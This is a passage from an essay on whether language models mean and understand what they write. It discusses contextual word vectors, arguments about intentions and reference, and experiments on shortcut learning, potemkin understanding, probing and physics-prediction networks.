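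The claim about vectors is true only of a model's input table, which stores one vector for each token. Older systems had only this kind of table. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that these systems had a single vector for "bank", whether the text was about rivers or money. In today's language models, each layer uses self-attention to mix information from other words into a word's vector, giving some words more weight than others. In models that write from left to right, this information comes only from earlier words. After a few layers, "bat" in "the vet examined the bat" no longer has the same vector as "bat" in "the batter dropped the bat".

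In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured this effect in GPT-2 and two other models. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across sentences. The words that varied most included "the" and "of", which are not ambiguous in the way "bat" is, so this variation doesn't show that the models were separating different meanings.

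Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested ambiguous words in three models, the largest with 32 billion weights. In one pair of sentences, a cat chased a mouse and someone replaced the batteries in a wireless mouse. The vectors for the shared word were furthest apart in the middle layers. They became more alike in the late layers, but the models' predictions of the next token differed most there. In a second experiment, Scott and colleagues replaced a vector in one sentence with the matching vector from the other, which pushed the predictions towards those for the sentence the vector came from. This is almost bound to happen in the final layer, because the model calculates its predictions from that layer's vectors. But that also means the output depends on vectors that context has already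 changed.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need another reason to deny that models have implicit intentions. On their account, Sita means the animal because one of two internal states leads her to speak. A model can also have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and these affect what it writes. When it answers the question about flying mammals, the question influences the vectors that produce the word "bat".

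The correction also weakens their objection to Cappelen and Dever's 2021 proposal. The objection was that a model has one vector for the name "Muhammad", so if most of the information in that vector came from a famous boxer, the name would refer to him even when the model was telling some other Muhammad his credit score. But in later layers, the name has different vectors in conversations about credit and about boxing.

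Context doesn't resolve every ambiguity. Another of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If a model wrote this with nothing before it, there might be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. But a few indeterminate sentences don't make everything else the model writes meaningless.

The more general part of the argument still stands. A vending machine can tell two coins apart without thinking about money, and a model might distinguish two uses of "bat" without either of its internal states being about an animal. The premise that meaning requires intentions also doesn't depend on how models store words.

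### One model, two languages

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but whose words have very different meanings. Text in the two languages is statistically identical. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and give the same answers, so nothing inside the model could determine which language its words belong to.

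Piantadosi and Hill would question how different the meanings could be. English speakers write that bats sleep in caves and eat insects. If "bat" meant "teapot" in English*, its speakers would have to write the same sentences about teapots just as often, so the words for caves, insects, sleeping and eating would have to change meaning to match. A reinterpretation that kept all these relations would preserve the words' conceptual roles. Only their reference would differ, which Piantadosi and Hill don't consider necessary for meaning. But they would then have to say that two communities talking about completely different things mean mostly the same by their words, which is hard to accept.

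Mandelkern and Linzen have an easier answer, because English* shows that the model's internal workings don't fix what its words mean, and externalists already believe this. They discuss Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about "water", yet each group's word referred to the liquid on its own planet. In the same way, two identical models could produce words that refer to different things because their training text came from different communities.

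Grindrod considers a similar case, in which a model learns to predict an artificial language whose words have no connection to the world. The model's words would have no reference to inherit, however good its predictions were. English* is different because people already use its words to talk about things. This answer is better than the one available to Piantadosi and Hill, but externalists still have to explain what makes a model part of a community's practice.

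### What a photocopy means

Some kinds of meaning may not require even an intention to defer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography falling into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make the copy. They call this derivative meaning, because it depends on what the biographer originally wrote.

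Language models also write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how those could inherit meaning. They begin with a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because both the words and the structure come from meaningful text. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence, but only by coincidence. Language models reliably produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish after training on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models' new sentences can inherit meaning too.

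Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but they use English* to argue that models are sensitive only to statistics and not to whether text is intelligible. The example doesn't show this, because English* is intelligible to its speakers. A photocopier can't distinguish the two languages either. It would print identical copies of a page of English and an identical-looking page of English*, and each copy would keep the meaning of its original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a better point when they say that a copier preserves an author's text, whereas a model combines words in ways that no author intended.

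Lederman and Mahowald also found an example that doesn't fit the comparison well. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description plausibly fits Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the model couldn't have copied the reference. They think the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for him. This is evidence of intentions if, as some philosophers believe, having intentions is just behaving in ways that intentions explain well. A sceptic can say that the reader connects the name to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising alternative.

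Even if the sceptic is right about Marion Starlight, most of what a model writes could still have derivative meaning, but that would not show that the model understands it. A reader can learn from a photocopied biography when Shakespeare was born, though neither the page nor the copier understands anything. Similarly, the Chinese answers that Searle hands out of his room could be meaningful even though he understands none of them. Mandelkern and Linzen also ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything. Piantadosi and Hill's claim has more to do with understanding because it concerns how a model's internal states relate to one another. Researchers can test that claim by looking inside a model.

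## What can experiments on language models show about understanding?

In 2022, 480 researchers in language technology were asked whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of these, 51% thought it could and 49% thought it couldn't. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite the result in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* as a sign of how evenly the field had split. The survey is now dated, since it was conducted in the year ChatGPT came out. It also concerned what a text-only model might do in principle rather than what existing models understood.

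Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps. One holds that large models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other holds that they have learned the form of language without its meaning, because they have no experience of the world. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

The two camps also differ over what counts as understanding. For Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding depends on concepts, which are mental models that include cause and effect, and people tend to make these models increasingly compact. In their example from astronomy, Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with circles that moved on other circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a single law of gravity. Someone with a model like Newton's needs very little data to deal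 with a new case.

Mitchell and Krakauer leave three possibilities open. Talking about understanding in language models might be a category error, because the models link words only to other words. Models might instead build something like human concepts without any physical experience. Or they might lack such concepts but have learned so many correlations that they can do whatever understanding lets people do, and perhaps this should count as a new kind of understanding.

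Experiments can't settle whether there is a category error, which depends on the arguments about meaning and intention. But researchers can use them to investigate what models can do and what goes on inside them. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a recent framework that similarly distinguishes ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands if it behaves well enough, from model-based accounts, on which it needs suitable internal representations, however good its scores are.

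### Stolen cars and the word "not"

A high test score is good evidence of understanding only if there is no easier way to get it. In one test, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Only the first connects the car thief to the claim about felons.

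BERT did nearly as well as people on the test. But Mitchell and Krakauer report that other researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When those researchers changed the questions so that these words no longer predicted the answer, BERT did little better than guessing. This is an example of shortcut learning, scoring well on a test by using accidental patterns in its data instead of the skill the test was meant to measure.

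Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models can exploit patterns too complicated for anyone to notice, and that any test might contain some. This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but it is almost impossible to refute as a general explanation of success, because one can always suppose that another pattern is undiscovered. The case against BERT was stronger because researchers identified the pattern, removed it and saw the score collapse. If a model keeps its score after a pattern is removed, it wasn't relying on that pattern.

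Mathematical proofs leave less room for shortcuts. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. In 2026, AI systems also proved results that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some of the proofs were checked by a computer program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a system can't pass the check by relying on cue words.

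Such proofs are strong evidence against the prediction that these systems would never reason well enough to solve hard new problems. They don't strictly refute predictions about text-only models, because today's systems have had other training too. Searle's argument already assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so a correct proof doesn't affect it. The checker illustrates his point, because it can certify a proof about prime numbers from the form of the symbols alone, and nobody thinks it knows what a prime number is.

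### Poems that don't rhyme

Failing a test might disprove understanding even if passing one doesn't prove it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts by explaining why exams work on people. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

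To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f ∈ F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

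This guarantee applies only to interpretations in F. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have, one that agrees with f\* on every question in S but differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and it misjudged about 27.5% of the examples. The paper reports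 the last figure as 55% because it doubles the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing would give a failure rate of 100%.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, produced lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. It is hard to imagine a person doing this. But Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples like this one, rather than people's scores, to show that people who understood the concepts would not fail the tasks. A good definition may also be weak evidence of understanding, since students can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection, and found that models which had also judged several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples.

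Another experiment in the study tested whether models contradict themselves, which doesn't require comparing them with people. A model had to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, say whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so about 1.5% of the time. Not all language models are therefore as inconsistent as GPT-4o, and the study covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

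It can also be hard to tell why a model made a mistake. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, based on a story about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Normally the person would expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled them. Ullman concluded that language models probably don't have a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. Other researchers later found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out that people can see through a transparent bag. In those cases the models had failed to infer that the person could see the popcorn, and may have had no trouble with false beliefs.

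Keller and Eisenmann object to treating understanding as all or nothing. A mistake can show that a model lacks an ability, or has it only in some situations, but concluding that the model understands nothing requires a further argument. They also describe a study in which a simple classifier used the activity inside a small language model to classify statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. A model may therefore give a false answer even when it contains the information needed for a true one.

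### A robot on a grid

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from the numbers inside a model. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes to find out whether a model trained only to predict text could keep track of what a program does.

Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million weights on 500,000 short programs for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The programs used five commands, which moved the robot forward, turned it left or right, and made it put down or pick up a marker. Before each program, the training text gave five starting grids and the final grid that the program produced from each, but never the grids in between. When given new sets of starting and final grids, the trained model wrote a working program for 92.4% of them.

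They then trained probes to read three facts from the model's internal state after each command: the robot's position, the direction it was facing, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The most powerful probe averaged about 82% accuracy, and the simplest about 63%.

However, a powerful probe could succeed even if the model stored only a list of the commands so far, because the probe could learn to work out the robot's path from them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to read the robot's new path from the same internal states. A plain list of commands would be equally useful under either meaning, but accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for the most powerful probe and by 10 for the simplest. This is good evidence that the model represented what the commands really did.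 But the most powerful probe was still right 76% of the time under the changed meanings, so it must have worked out much of the path itself.

Bender and Koller's Java test excluded examples of what programs do with particular inputs. Jin and Rinard's training text included five such examples for every program, which made the task considerably easier. Their programs also had no loops or conditions. Their result still counts against Bender and Koller's claim that developers would have to equip a system to interpret unit tests, because the examples served the same purpose as unit tests and the model was trained to predict them like any other text.

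Probes show what information a model contains, but not whether the model uses it. Keller and Eisenmann describe circuit tracing, which follows how patterns of activity inside a model contribute to its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. This suggests the model worked out the answer in two steps rather than simply recalling a phrase. But the method works for only some prompts, and researchers have to label many of the patterns by hand.

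### Cats, dogs and airplanes

Jin and Rinard's grids were also text, so their model never had to connect words with anything other than text. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) describes an experiment closer to Bender and Koller's photo test, in which nothing links the pictures to the text.

They made use of the fact that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane" in a language model, and that models trained on pictures arrange cats, dogs and airplanes in a similar way. Let X(i, j) be the distance between picture categories i and j, and Y(k, l) the distance between words k and l. A program looks for the pairing π, which assigns a word π(i) to each picture category i, that makes the total

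Σ [X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j))]²

over all i and j as small as possible. With ten categories there are about 3.6 million pairings to choose from. The best vision model, DINOv2, had learned from pictures without any captions. In one collection of ten categories, the program matched up to 80% of them to the right words, and in another it matched all ten. Random pairing would get 10% right on average.

This was still much easier than Bender and Koller's test, since counting the jumping dogs in a picture would take far more than matching ten words. Schnaus and colleagues also averaged the pictures in each category, so somebody had already separated the cats from the dogs. When a program had to sort the pictures as well, it labeled at most 51% of them correctly. For larger numbers of categories, they picked sets in which they already knew that the two patterns of distances agreed, and accuracy still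 fell as the sets grew. They think the method is very unlikely to work for abstract concepts such as freedom of speech.

The result does help to answer the objection that the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject. This is possible in principle, but the relations among just ten categories were often enough to find the right subject here. That supports Piantadosi and Hill's view that text preserves some of the structure of people's concepts. The result isn't evidence that a text-only model connects words to pictures itself, because a separate program with access to both sets of distances did the matching.

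### Kepler or Newton?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned Mitchell and Krakauer's example of human understanding into an experiment. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems outside its training data.

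Kepler could predict orbits too. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, using a limited number of correct answers. If it already relied on something like Newton's law, it should have been able to work out the rest. They then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The correct formula is

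F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple learning program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

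Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. But when one of these networks was further trained to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves right. It had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training without information about which bins were next to each other. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added small random errors to the training data to make the network less sensitive to errors in its own predictions. When the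 network could use the last 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse from it almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it could use only the last two positions, the reverse was true.

The physics suggests why. If r(t) is a planet's position at time t, its position a short time Δt later is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. A network with only two positions to go on has to work out the acceleration, and therefore something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and this actually gave more accurate predictions. Networks of this kind can therefore represent Newton's force, but training them to predict well doesn't necessarily lead them to it. Liu and colleagues succeeded by building in something they already knew from Newton's physics, which is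 that the last two positions are enough. They also showed only that a probe could read the force from the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network could apply the law to a new task.

These networks had never processed a sentence, whereas chatbots are trained on text that mentions Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a small test on three chatbot models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at ten points along it, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the values at the other points. Most of the predictions were poor. The chatbots resemble the models that could define a concept but not use it, although many people who have learned Newton's law might also fail to recognise it in ten unlabelled numbers.

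Newton's law is also a very high standard for understanding. Kepler never discovered it, yet people still credit him with understanding something about the planets. Mitchell and Krakauer count his ellipses as a step towards understanding, so on their account a network that has learned to fit ellipses may have made some progress towards understanding too.
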